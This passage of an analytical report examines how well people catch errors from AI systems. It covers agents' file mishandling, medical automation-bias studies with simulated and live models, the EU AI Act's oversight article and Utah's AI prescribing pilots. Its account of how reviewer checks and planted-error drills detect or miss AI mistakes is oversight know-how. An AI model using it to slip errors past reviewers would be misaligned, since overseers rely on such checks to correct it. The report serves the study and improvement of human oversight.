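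Approval doesn't show that the user understood the request either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let the agent act without asking them, and in 31 the approval prompt did not make the consequences clear (some cases involved both). For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. These reports can't show how often users catch bad actions, because people rarely report the ones they stop.

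To calculate H from real use, someone would have to check a random sample of the actions that people approved. If people rejected 30 of 1,000 proposed actions, two of which were bad, and the audit suggested that eight of the 970 approved actions were also bad, the detection rate would be 2 ÷ (2 + 8) = 20%. Most teams don't have the records for this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that only 20% of the developers it studied logged or audited what their agents did.

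## Automation bias in medicine under scripted, planted-error and live designs

Doctors were checking advice from machines long before programmers began approving commands from AI agents. Researchers have tested doctors with simulated AI, with chatbot advice containing planted errors, and with working models, so we can compare these designs within one field.

### Following bad advice and missing what the aid missed

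Research on automation bias began in aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring algorithms, quotes Mosier and colleagues' definition, in which a commission error is following wrong advice and an omission error is missing a problem that the aid failed to detect. According to *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, Skitka and colleagues argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or think hard about what they have.

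*Check the box!*, a paper on AI in personnel selection, describes flight-simulator experiments that also tested remedies for automation bias. Holding people responsible for their accuracy or overall performance reduced the bias. People who had learned about the bias and been encouraged to verify the system also did better than a control group. But crews were as prone to the bias as people working alone, so having a second doctor look at the same AI output may not reduce it in hospitals.

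Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both kinds of mistake in medicine. They asked 120 Australian medical students to prescribe drugs for nine invented patients in simulated prescribing software. Each patient's list contained one dangerous prescription. For three patients the software correctly warned about it, and for three it gave no warnings. For the other three it missed the dangerous prescription and raised a false alarm about a safe one. The students knew the alerts were occasionally wrong, and could open a drug reference to check them.

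Students missed the dangerous prescription 49% of the time without alerts, 8% with correct alerts and 78% when the alert system wrongly gave no warning. They withheld the safe drug 7% of the time without alerts and 64% after a false alarm. Relative to students' performance without alerts, the two errors had similar effects. The missing warning reduced the share of dangerous prescriptions they caught by 56%, and the false alarm reduced the share of safe drugs they prescribed by 61%. The false alarm's effect was about twice as large in percentage points (57 against 29) because students without alerts already missed half the dangerous prescriptions, so they had fewer correct decisions to lose.

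A language model can cause both kinds of mistake, for instance by inventing an allergy in a summary of a patient's record or by leaving out a real one. Most of the diagnostic studies below measure only whether doctors follow a wrong suggestion, so they provide little evidence about omissions.

### Simulated AI and deliberate bias

In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into the standard categories for how suspicious a breast scan looks. They believed a new AI product had suggested a category for each scan, but the researchers had simulated the AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct so that the system would seem credible, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of the mammograms when the suggestion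 was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

These are among the largest effects in the field, but they come from comparing wrong suggestions with correct ones. Part of the 60-point drop among inexperienced radiologists could come from the correct suggestions helping them, and the comparison can't show how much.

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) had the same limitation. In the study, 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine reviewed eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. Human experts had written all the advice, and each participant received two pieces that were wrong. Some participants read that the advice came from an AI called CHEST-AI, and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson.

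Labeling the advice as coming from an AI made no detectable difference to radiologists' diagnostic accuracy. They rated the advice as worse when it had that label, but followed it about as often. A survey of their opinions would therefore have suggested more caution than their diagnoses showed.

The published figures imply that radiologists rejected about 50% of the wrong advice (28% rejected both wrong diagnoses, 44% rejected one and 28% rejected neither), while the other doctors rejected about 38%. Radiologists were 40 points more accurate with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors 38 points, so they rejected about 10% and 25% of the correct advice respectively. In signal-detection terms, d′ was about 1.3 for radiologists and about 0.4 for the other doctors, so expertise improved their ability to tell good advice from bad and did not simply make them more suspicious.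 Both groups may look better than they were, because Gaube and colleagues counted any rejection of a wrong diagnosis as correct, even if the doctor replaced it with another wrong one.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) included cases without AI, so their study can measure AI's harm and help separately. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. Participants saw six AI predictions, three of them from a deliberately biased model (AHRQ PSNet, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, 2024). About half the participants also saw images meant to explain the predictions.

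Clinicians were about 73% accurate without AI, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The trade publication Healthcare Dive reports that a standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points and the biased model lowered it by 11.3. Adding explanations recovered 2.3 of those points, a gain that could be due to chance. The researchers chose the bias, so it matters little for this comparison whether software or a researcher produced each prediction.

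The loss is much smaller than in the mammogram study, and the scoring may be one reason. Participants assessed pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and the score averaged over all the assessments, so a biased prediction about one condition could leave the other two judgements unaffected.

### Errors in a language model's saved advice

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, planted errors in advice from ChatGPT-4o. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult the advice or ignore it. Half received unmodified advice, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases.

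The doctors given unmodified advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those whose advice included errors. After adjustment, the difference was 18.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6).

That average includes the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the average loss on the three flawed cases is twice as large, about 29 points from the raw figures and 37 from the adjusted ones. The loss on the flawed cases would be smaller if finding an error also made doctors doubt sound advice. In either case, 20 hours of training did not prevent a substantial loss.

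Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, used GPT-4's natural errors instead. They saved its answers to 20 difficult cases with scans and left every mistake in. They then randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with answers in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

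| Format | GPT-4's first diagnosis wrong | Radiologists followed it when wrong | Radiologists followed it when right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 5 of 20 | 25–31% | 81–90% |
| List of five | 7 of 20 | 63–80% | 75–88% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4 of 20 | 30% | 91–94% |

The ranges cover cases where GPT-4's explanation was correct and cases where it was wrong. Radiologists who saw a list followed wrong diagnoses more than twice as often as the others. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering other diagnoses. However, GPT-4's mistakes differed between formats, and those in the lists may have been harder to reject. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points over no AI, while the smaller gains from the other two formats could be due to chance.

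A newer study, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), seems to show that doctors rarely accept a model's mistakes. The trial gave 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, up to ten difficult cases. Those in the AI group answered, saw a saved suggestion from GPT-5 and could then revise their answer. The share who included the right diagnosis among their top three rose from 25.4% to 57.5%. Only one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after an incorrect suggestion.

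The 69 appears to include every answer that was right at first, whatever GPT-5 suggested, because the AI group gave about half of the 556 answers and 25.4% of that half is about 70. But only the cases where GPT-5 was wrong can show how often a wrong suggestion spoils a right answer. If there were just ten such cases among the 69, for example, the relevant rate would be 10% instead of 1.5%. There is clearer evidence that participants often ignored good advice. When they were wrong and GPT-5 was right, they corrected their answer only 48% of the time.

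The same problem affects *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI* (2026), in which radiologists used the language model DeepSeek-R1. With the model, 104 of 500 diagnoses changed from wrong to right and 24 from right to wrong. The net gain is large, but without a count of the model's wrong suggestions, the 24 new errors don't show how often radiologists caught its mistakes.

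### Working models

The most informative live study is *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026). Thirteen Spanish family doctors each held 20 spoken consultations with patients played by GPT-4o. A separate assistant, also built on GPT-4o, listened to the conversation but had no access to the patient's script. In 140 randomly chosen consultations, the doctor could see the assistant's likely diagnoses and suggested questions. In the other 120, the assistant ran with its output hidden.

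The consultations with a hidden assistant show how often doctors would have made its mistakes anyway. Doctors' first diagnosis matched the assistant's wrong main suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when they could see it and in 19 of 47 (40%) when it was hidden. The adjusted difference was 17 points (95% confidence interval −3 to 37), so it could be due to chance. Without the hidden assistant for comparison, a researcher would have reported overreliance of 57%, although doctors might have made most of those mistakes without seeing the suggestion.

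Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, similarly distinguish agreeing with an AI from being influenced by it. They analysed over 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians and found that agreement with the AI reached 81%, while the AI's influence on decision quality varied greatly between tasks.

Doctors' correct diagnoses in the Spanish study can also be split by whether the assistant was right. Doctors who saw its suggestions got 79 first diagnoses right. Of these, 73 matched a correct suggestion, leaving six that were right when the assistant was wrong. When the suggestions were hidden, doctors got 61 right, of which 47 matched a correct suggestion, leaving 14 that were right when the assistant was wrong.

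| | Suggestion visible | Suggestion hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
| Assistant wrong | 6 of 51 (12%) | 14 of 47 (30%) |

Seeing a correct suggestion raised doctors' accuracy by about 18 points, and seeing a wrong one lowered it by about 18. A rough 95% interval for the loss is 2 to 34 points, and the real uncertainty is greater because the same 13 doctors supplied all the data. The comparison is also not perfectly randomised, because the assistant's visible prompts could change what a doctor asked and therefore whether the assistant was right. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, although the company has no obvious interest in showing that its errors mislead doctors.

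The best-known live trial provides no such figures. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 through ChatGPT as well as their usual references, and the rest had only the references. The researchers scored both the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 scored 92% when the researchers prompted it directly.

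The published comparison does not separate cases where GPT-4 gave a doctor the right diagnosis from those where it gave a wrong one. The low score with GPT-4 could mean that doctors rejected good answers, or that their own questions drew worse answers than the researchers' prompts did. The score doesn't measure how well doctors caught errors, and with six cases and such a strong model there may have been few to catch. The researchers saved transcripts of nearly all the conversations, so it should be possible to classify each answer as right or wrong and see how the doctor responded.

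Other trials report bigger benefits but leave the same gap. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), students found the right diagnosis in 77.5% of cases with a language model and 32.4% without one. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% or 85% with an AI, depending on how they worked with it. The AI alone scored 90%.

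### The studies side by side

The table lists the studies that report enough to compare. The loss is accuracy without AI minus accuracy with wrong advice, in percentage points. A dash means the reported results don't provide the figure.

| Study | AI | Wrong advice | Accuracy, advice right | Accuracy, advice wrong | Accuracy without AI | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced | Simulated | 12 of 40 | 80% | 20% | – | – |
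| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced | Simulated | 12 of 40 | 82% | 46% | – | – |
| Gaube and colleagues, radiologists | Simulated | 2 of 8 | 90% | 50% | – | – |
| Gaube and colleagues, other doctors | Simulated | 2 of 8 | 75% | 38% | – | – |
| Lyell and colleagues, dangerous drug | Simulated | 3 of 6 | 92% | 22% | 51% | 29 |
| Lyell and colleagues, safe drug | Simulated | 3 of 6 | 95% | 36% | 93% | 57 |
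| Jabbour and colleagues | Deliberately biased predictions | 3 of 6 | 76% | 62% | 73% | 11 |
| Qazi and colleagues | Saved text, planted errors | 3 of 6 | 91% | About 62% | – | – |
| Spitzer and colleagues, single diagnosis | Saved text, natural errors | 5 of 20 | 81–90% | – | – | – |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | Saved text, natural errors | 23% | – | – | 37% | – |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Live, natural errors | 51 of 140 | 82% | 12% | 30% | 18 |
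| Goh and colleagues | Live | – | – | – | 74% | – |

The 76% entry for Jabbour and colleagues is accuracy with the standard model, which may not have been right every time. The 30% entry for Cusacovich and colleagues covers only the consultations in which the hidden assistant was wrong. Across all consultations without visible suggestions, doctors' first diagnosis was right 51% of the time.

Automation bias explains only part of the gap between doctors' accuracy with right advice and their accuracy with wrong advice. In the live study that gap is 70 points. About 18 of them come from the harm of seeing a wrong suggestion, and another 18 or so from the help of seeing a correct one. The remaining 35 are unrelated to the advice, because doctors who saw no suggestions were also much less accurate on the cases that the assistant got wrong (30%, against 64% on the cases it got right).

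Natural errors in this study therefore tended to fall on cases that doctors also found hard. Planting errors at random, as Gaube and colleagues did, puts many of them on cases that doctors could have solved alone. Those errors should be easier to catch, so random planting makes doctors look like better supervisors than they would be with a real model. But it can also make wrong advice look more harmful, because more of that advice falls on cases that doctors would otherwise have got right.

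Dividing each loss by the accuracy without AI adjusts for this difference in starting accuracy. In the live study, wrong advice reduced doctors' correct diagnoses by about 60%, close to the reductions of 56% and 61% in the simulated prescribing study. The match may be a coincidence, because a rough interval for the live figure runs from 6% to 83%. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, biased predictions reduced clinicians' correct judgements by only about 15%. The two studies with scripted errors therefore differ from each other far more than the prescribing study differs from the live one.

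### Expertise, tasks and displays

Several differences in the table are unrelated to scripting. In the mammogram study, the gap in accuracy between right and wrong AI suggestions was 60 points for inexperienced radiologists and 37 for very experienced ones, although both groups rated the same scans with the same simulated AI. Comparing inexperienced radiologists in a simulated study with experienced ones in a live study would make the live model look safer because of the difference in experience alone.

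Cusacovich and colleagues also found that the assistant helped less able doctors most. For the weakest quarter of doctors, it raised the share of consultations with a correct diagnosis among the doctor's top three by about 35 percentage points, but it made no clear difference for the strongest. This result is less secure because the researchers judged ability from the same unassisted consultations they used as the comparison. A doctor who happened to do badly in those would count as weak and then seem to improve with the assistant.

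The task also matters, because a doctor who sorts mammograms into several categories can be wrong in more ways than one who accepts or rejects a diagnosis. The display can matter even more. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists followed between about a quarter and four-fifths of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses, depending on the format of the display and the errors in it.

Researchers who test a real model can still control how common its errors are by choosing the cases, so even error frequency doesn't neatly separate scripted studies from live ones. Cusacovich and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases, and their live assistant was wrong 36% of the time, more often than the simulated AI in the mammogram study. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes a Japanese trial in which a real AI listed ten possible diagnoses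 for each case. The right diagnosis was missing from the list in eight of the 16 cases. If people check less when errors are rare, both trials could overstate how well doctors would supervise a more accurate model.

A real AI can also mislead experts as much as a simulated one. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (2026), the AI disagreed with the reference standard in 12% of cases. Readers followed it in 70% of the cases where it missed a finding and in about three-quarters of those where it raised a false alarm. The false-alarm figure is approximate because the reported shares for following and not following the AI add up to more than 100%. Readers might have made some of these mistakes without the AI.

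*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) compared second readers who read after a real AI with second readers who read after a human. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that the final decision was right were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. The second readers may have trusted the AI less, or its mistakes may have been easier to spot than a human's. An experiment that changes only the label on the advice, like Gaube and colleagues' study, can't test the second explanation because both advisers make the same errors.

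### From the laboratory to the clinic

Experiments that use a live model can still differ from ordinary work in other ways. Cusacovich and colleagues used simulated patients, and Goh and colleagues had doctors read cases under a time limit. Radiologists may behave differently in a study than at work even with no AI to supervise.

Gur and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, had nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms in a laboratory. Each radiologist had read some of them before in the clinic, but not others. The researchers compared the radiologists' decisions in the two settings about whether to recall women for further tests. On average, the radiologists performed better in the clinic and differed less from one another there. An experiment could therefore make doctors look less accurate and less consistent than they are with real patients.

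The mammogram study by Evans and colleagues, described earlier, found that radiologists missed a larger share of cancers in normal work than in a later test session. This doesn't strictly contradict the result from Gur and colleagues, who judged overall performance, which also depends on how many healthy women the radiologists recall. But together the two results rule out a simple correction, such as assuming that doctors always do better with real patients. The same uncertainty applies to laboratory studies that use a live model.

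*Black Box Warning* describes a study from real care of software that reads electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. When the software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the mistake in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. The acceptance rate was much higher in most of the simulated studies, but their tasks and software were also different, and a clinician can check a suspicious heart rhythm by looking at the recording.

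A trial of a chatbot used before specialist appointments found even less sign of automation bias. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) tested whether a program could tell which notes came from doctors who had the chatbot's help. The program did little better than chance, and the two groups' notes did not differ reliably on diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but doctors could still have missed some of the chatbot's mistakes, because a few accepted errors would barely change the notes as a whole.

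*The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (2026), a study of fracture detection, shows how a record of real decisions can hide shared mistakes. Radiologists could use or ignore an AI's findings. Across 1,143 cases, which counted each fracture separately, the AI alone was wrong 68 times and the radiologists with AI support were wrong 76 times. The two disagreed in 144 cases, which is exactly 68 + 76. So they were never wrong about the same case, and the radiologists appear to have overruled all of the AI's mistakes.

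That would be surprising, since the radiologists missed 57 fractures that the AI had found. More likely, the reference standard treated agreement between the AI and the radiologist as correct. If so, a fracture that both missed would count as a healthy bone, and a false alarm that the radiologist accepted would count as a fracture. To find those errors, someone would have to re-examine scans on which the two agreed, without knowing what either had concluded.

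## How safety reports and laws use this evidence

Policymakers who want to know whether people catch an AI's errors may rely on a summary of the research. A prominent one is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has about a page on automation bias.

### The studies behind one page

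Twelve works support most of that page, and three of them have a clear design. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested automation that did not use AI, Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists a simulated AI, and Qazi and colleagues gave doctors advice saved from ChatGPT with errors planted in it.

Four of the others are reviews (by Goddard and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera, Parasuraman and Manzey, and Passi and Vorvoreanu), and one is a policy paper by Kahn and colleagues.

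The remaining four studies are Horowitz and Kahn on national security, Kücking and colleagues on decision support, Ohde and colleagues on reviewing text from language models, and Beck and colleagues on labelling data. Neither their titles nor Bengio and colleagues' descriptions show which design they used. So none of the 12 studies is clearly a vignette study or a test of a live model, though some of these four could be.

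The table sorts the page's main claims by how far the cited evidence reaches.

| Claim | Cited evidence | Direct or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Automation without AI leads people to miss problems and follow wrong advice | An experiment and a review on such automation | Direct |
| People show automation bias with AI, including in medical diagnosis | Simulated AI, planted errors in saved text, two works of unclear design | Direct for scripted errors, inferred for a live model's own errors |
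| The bias varies with task, interface and accountability | A 2017 review | Direct for older automation, inferred for chatbots |
| A preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts the bias | An experiment from 2000 and a review from 2010 | Direct for older automation, inferred for chatbots |
| People correct fewer wrong suggestions when correcting takes effort or they like AI | One experiment with 2,784 people | Direct for that task, inferred for others |
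| Slow, deliberate thinking counteracts shortcuts | Several works, including the meal study | Direct for simulated AI, inferred for live models |

Most of the page's inferences are modest. It gives no catch rates and claims only that automation bias exists and that certain factors strengthen or weaken it. For those claims to hold, only the direction of an effect has to carry over to live models. Using the 20% accuracy of Dratsch and colleagues' inexperienced radiologists to forecast accuracy in a hospital would require the figure itself to carry over.

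The wording is looser in the summary box that opens the chapter. In the main text, Bengio and colleagues describe Beck and colleagues' participants as correcting "erroneous suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system". The box calls these "erroneous AI suggestions". The shorter version may be accurate, since the title of Beck and colleagues' paper refers to AI-generated suggestions. But a policymaker can't tell from either version whether a model made the errors or researchers planted them.

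Bengio and colleagues also write, without a citation, that evidence of automation bias with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. Only two of the 12 titles mention language models. The page also describes another study, in which people who wrote with a chatbot shifted towards the opinions it suggested, but that shows influence, and the participants had no error to catch. The claim is still plausible. For example, doctors in the Spanish consultations with a live assistant did worse when they could see a wrong suggestion.

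Elsewhere in the same edition, Bengio and colleagues warn that tests of a model before release do not reliably predict how it behaves in use. The page on automation bias has no similar warning about tests of the people who supervise models, although the chapter mentions that researchers have little access to data on real use.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. Providers must design these systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons during the period in which they are in use".

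The article then requires that the design enable overseers to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system, a tendency the article calls automation bias.

None of this applies yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The start date for AI embedded in products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing-industry federation. A limited search found no 2026 guidance on how to show that an overseer meets the article's requirements.

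Those requirements can reasonably be read as a duty about design or about results. The list of abilities suggests a duty about design, which a provider can meet with clear instructions, a readable display and a working stop button, without anyone measuring how many errors an overseer catches. But the word "effectively" suggests a duty about results, because oversight that misses most errors is hard to call effective.

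Scripted experiments support the design duty well. A legislator deciding whether to require warnings, training and an override button needs to know whether people sometimes follow a machine's wrong advice, and every type of experiment that tested for this has found that some do. These precautions may still be worthwhile if the true rate is 20% instead of 60%, though they can also make people reject good advice.

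The same experiments can't show whether a particular overseer meets the duty about results. Suppose a provider reports that online workers caught 80% of planted errors on its loan-assessment screen. A bank's loan officers could do better because they know the work, or worse because real errors are rarer and more plausible.

Of the abilities listed in the article, awareness of automation bias is the easiest to document and probably the least informative. A quiz can show that loan officers know what the term means, but planted errors still misled the AI-trained doctors in Qazi and colleagues' study. The table lists stronger forms of evidence for each ability.

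| Ability | Evidence that an overseer has it |
|---|---|
| Notice malfunctions | Shares of wrong and correct outputs flagged (H and F) during normal work |
| Resist automation bias | Accuracy on similar cases with the AI's output visible and hidden |
| Interpret the output | Correct answers about what a given output does and doesn't imply |
| Override the output | Overrides that took effect, including under time pressure |
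| Stop the system | Timed drills on the system in use |

"Resist" is stronger than the article's "remain aware", but awareness that doesn't change any decision protects nobody.

The cheapest way to estimate H is to slip known errors into an overseer's work. Bengio and colleagues mention a proposal along these lines, called reliance drills, for organisations that want to monitor overreliance. The number of errors needed depends on the catch rate to be shown. If an overseer's true catch rate were H₀, the chance of catching all n test errors would be H₀ⁿ. To rule out rates below H₀ with 95% confidence, n must be large enough that:

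H₀ⁿ ≤ 0.05

An overseer would have to catch 29 errors out of 29 to show a catch rate of at least 90%, and 299 out of 299 to show at least 99%.

A good test result from overseers' first week can also be out of date by their second year if they have lost the skill they use to check the system. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced.

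Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera to a watch list. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. If each wrongly confirms 40% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 16% of false matches, but if the same lookalikes fool both, the figure stays at 40%. The flight-simulator crews described earlier were as prone to automation bias as people working alone, but crew members worked together, so the result may not apply to separate checks. Measuring how often two verifiers make the same mistake would show how much the rule helps.

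### Review as a safeguard in Utah

Utah already relies on human review in medicine. In October 2026 the state let an AI from the company Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). In the first stage, limited to 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). In the second, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily afterwards. In the third, a physician reviews only a weekly sample.

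The AI uses facial images and structured clinical data to choose from preapproved treatments, as ASCO AI in Oncology also reports. It offers only topical treatments and does not handle severe acne. These limits reduce the harm from a bad prescription whether or not a physician notices it, so patient safety doesn't depend on review alone.

Approval in advance can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient, whereas a later review can only correct one the patient may already be using. Reviewing a weekly sample leaves most prescriptions unread, so it can reveal a pattern of errors but will catch few individual ones. If the sample covered 10% of prescriptions and physicians noticed 60% of the errors in it, they would catch 6% of all errors.

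None of the stages measures how well the physicians detect errors. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases, but a high agreement rate, like the 97% approval rate for Claude Code, could mean either that the AI is accurate or that the reviewers are inattentive. If physicians found no errors in 100 prescriptions, the AI could still be making errors that they would notice in as many as 3% of prescriptions. If they notice only half of all errors, the true error rate could be 6%.

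An earlier Utah pilot shows how an agreement rate can rise without anyone looking for missed errors. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, and in the pilot's first phase a physician must authorise each renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the company's physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommended renewals. When they disagreed, a second physician reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one physician found the renewal appropriate.

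The second physician saw only the cases the first had questioned, so this step could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Reviewing a random sample of the approved 91% could have revealed renewals that the first physician should have stopped.

Physicians also considered 31% of the AI's refusals to renew too cautious, and one of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals. If it does, the AI will make different errors, and agreement rates from before the change will be a poor guide to the new version. Utah's AI policy office has since begun an independent review.

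In a third pilot, Legion's AI renews psychiatric medication, and whether it gets more autonomy depends on how often physicians agree with it. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must agree with more than 98% of the AI's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000 before the pilot moves to monthly sampling.

Suppose this AI is wrong in 4% of cases, or ten of the first 250, and physicians never object to a correct decision. If they catch all ten errors, agreement is 96% and the AI fails, but if they catch only four, agreement is 98.4% and it passes. In the next 1,000 cases, it passes only if they miss at least 31 of its 40 errors. The rule therefore works well with careful reviewers, but careless ones would let a poor system through. It also gives a company that employs its own reviewers a reason to prefer reviewers who rarely object.

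The American College of Physicians raised a related objection, arguing that agreement rates alone do not show that Doctronic's AI is safe to use independently. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about Doctronic in April 2026. The board called for the pilot's immediate suspension.

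Utah had some grounds for declining to suspend the pilot. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and physicians as no worse than minor-to-moderate risk. Physicians were still authorising every request, and the system automatically blocked controlled drugs. But Doctronic's ratings cover only the disagreements. If the AI and the physician both got a renewal wrong, the error would appear in the records as an agreement unless it harmed a patient and somebody reported it.

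At modest cost, Utah could learn more about how well physicians detect the AI's errors. In a random half of Nolla's cases, the physician could choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice. Dermatologists who had seen neither choice could then judge which prescriptions were wrong. If physicians picked the AI's wrong treatment more often when they saw it before choosing, the difference would measure how much the AI misleads them.

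The first 100 patients are too few to give a useful estimate of the catch rate. If the AI made four errors and the physician caught two, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. Adding 29 known errors, and blocking them from reaching patients, would give a better estimate. But more than a fifth of the prescriptions would then be wrong, about the same share as in many scripted experiments, and physicians might check more carefully than they would with an accurate AI. The weekly samples would suit this test better because Utah could spread the known errors thinly over many months.
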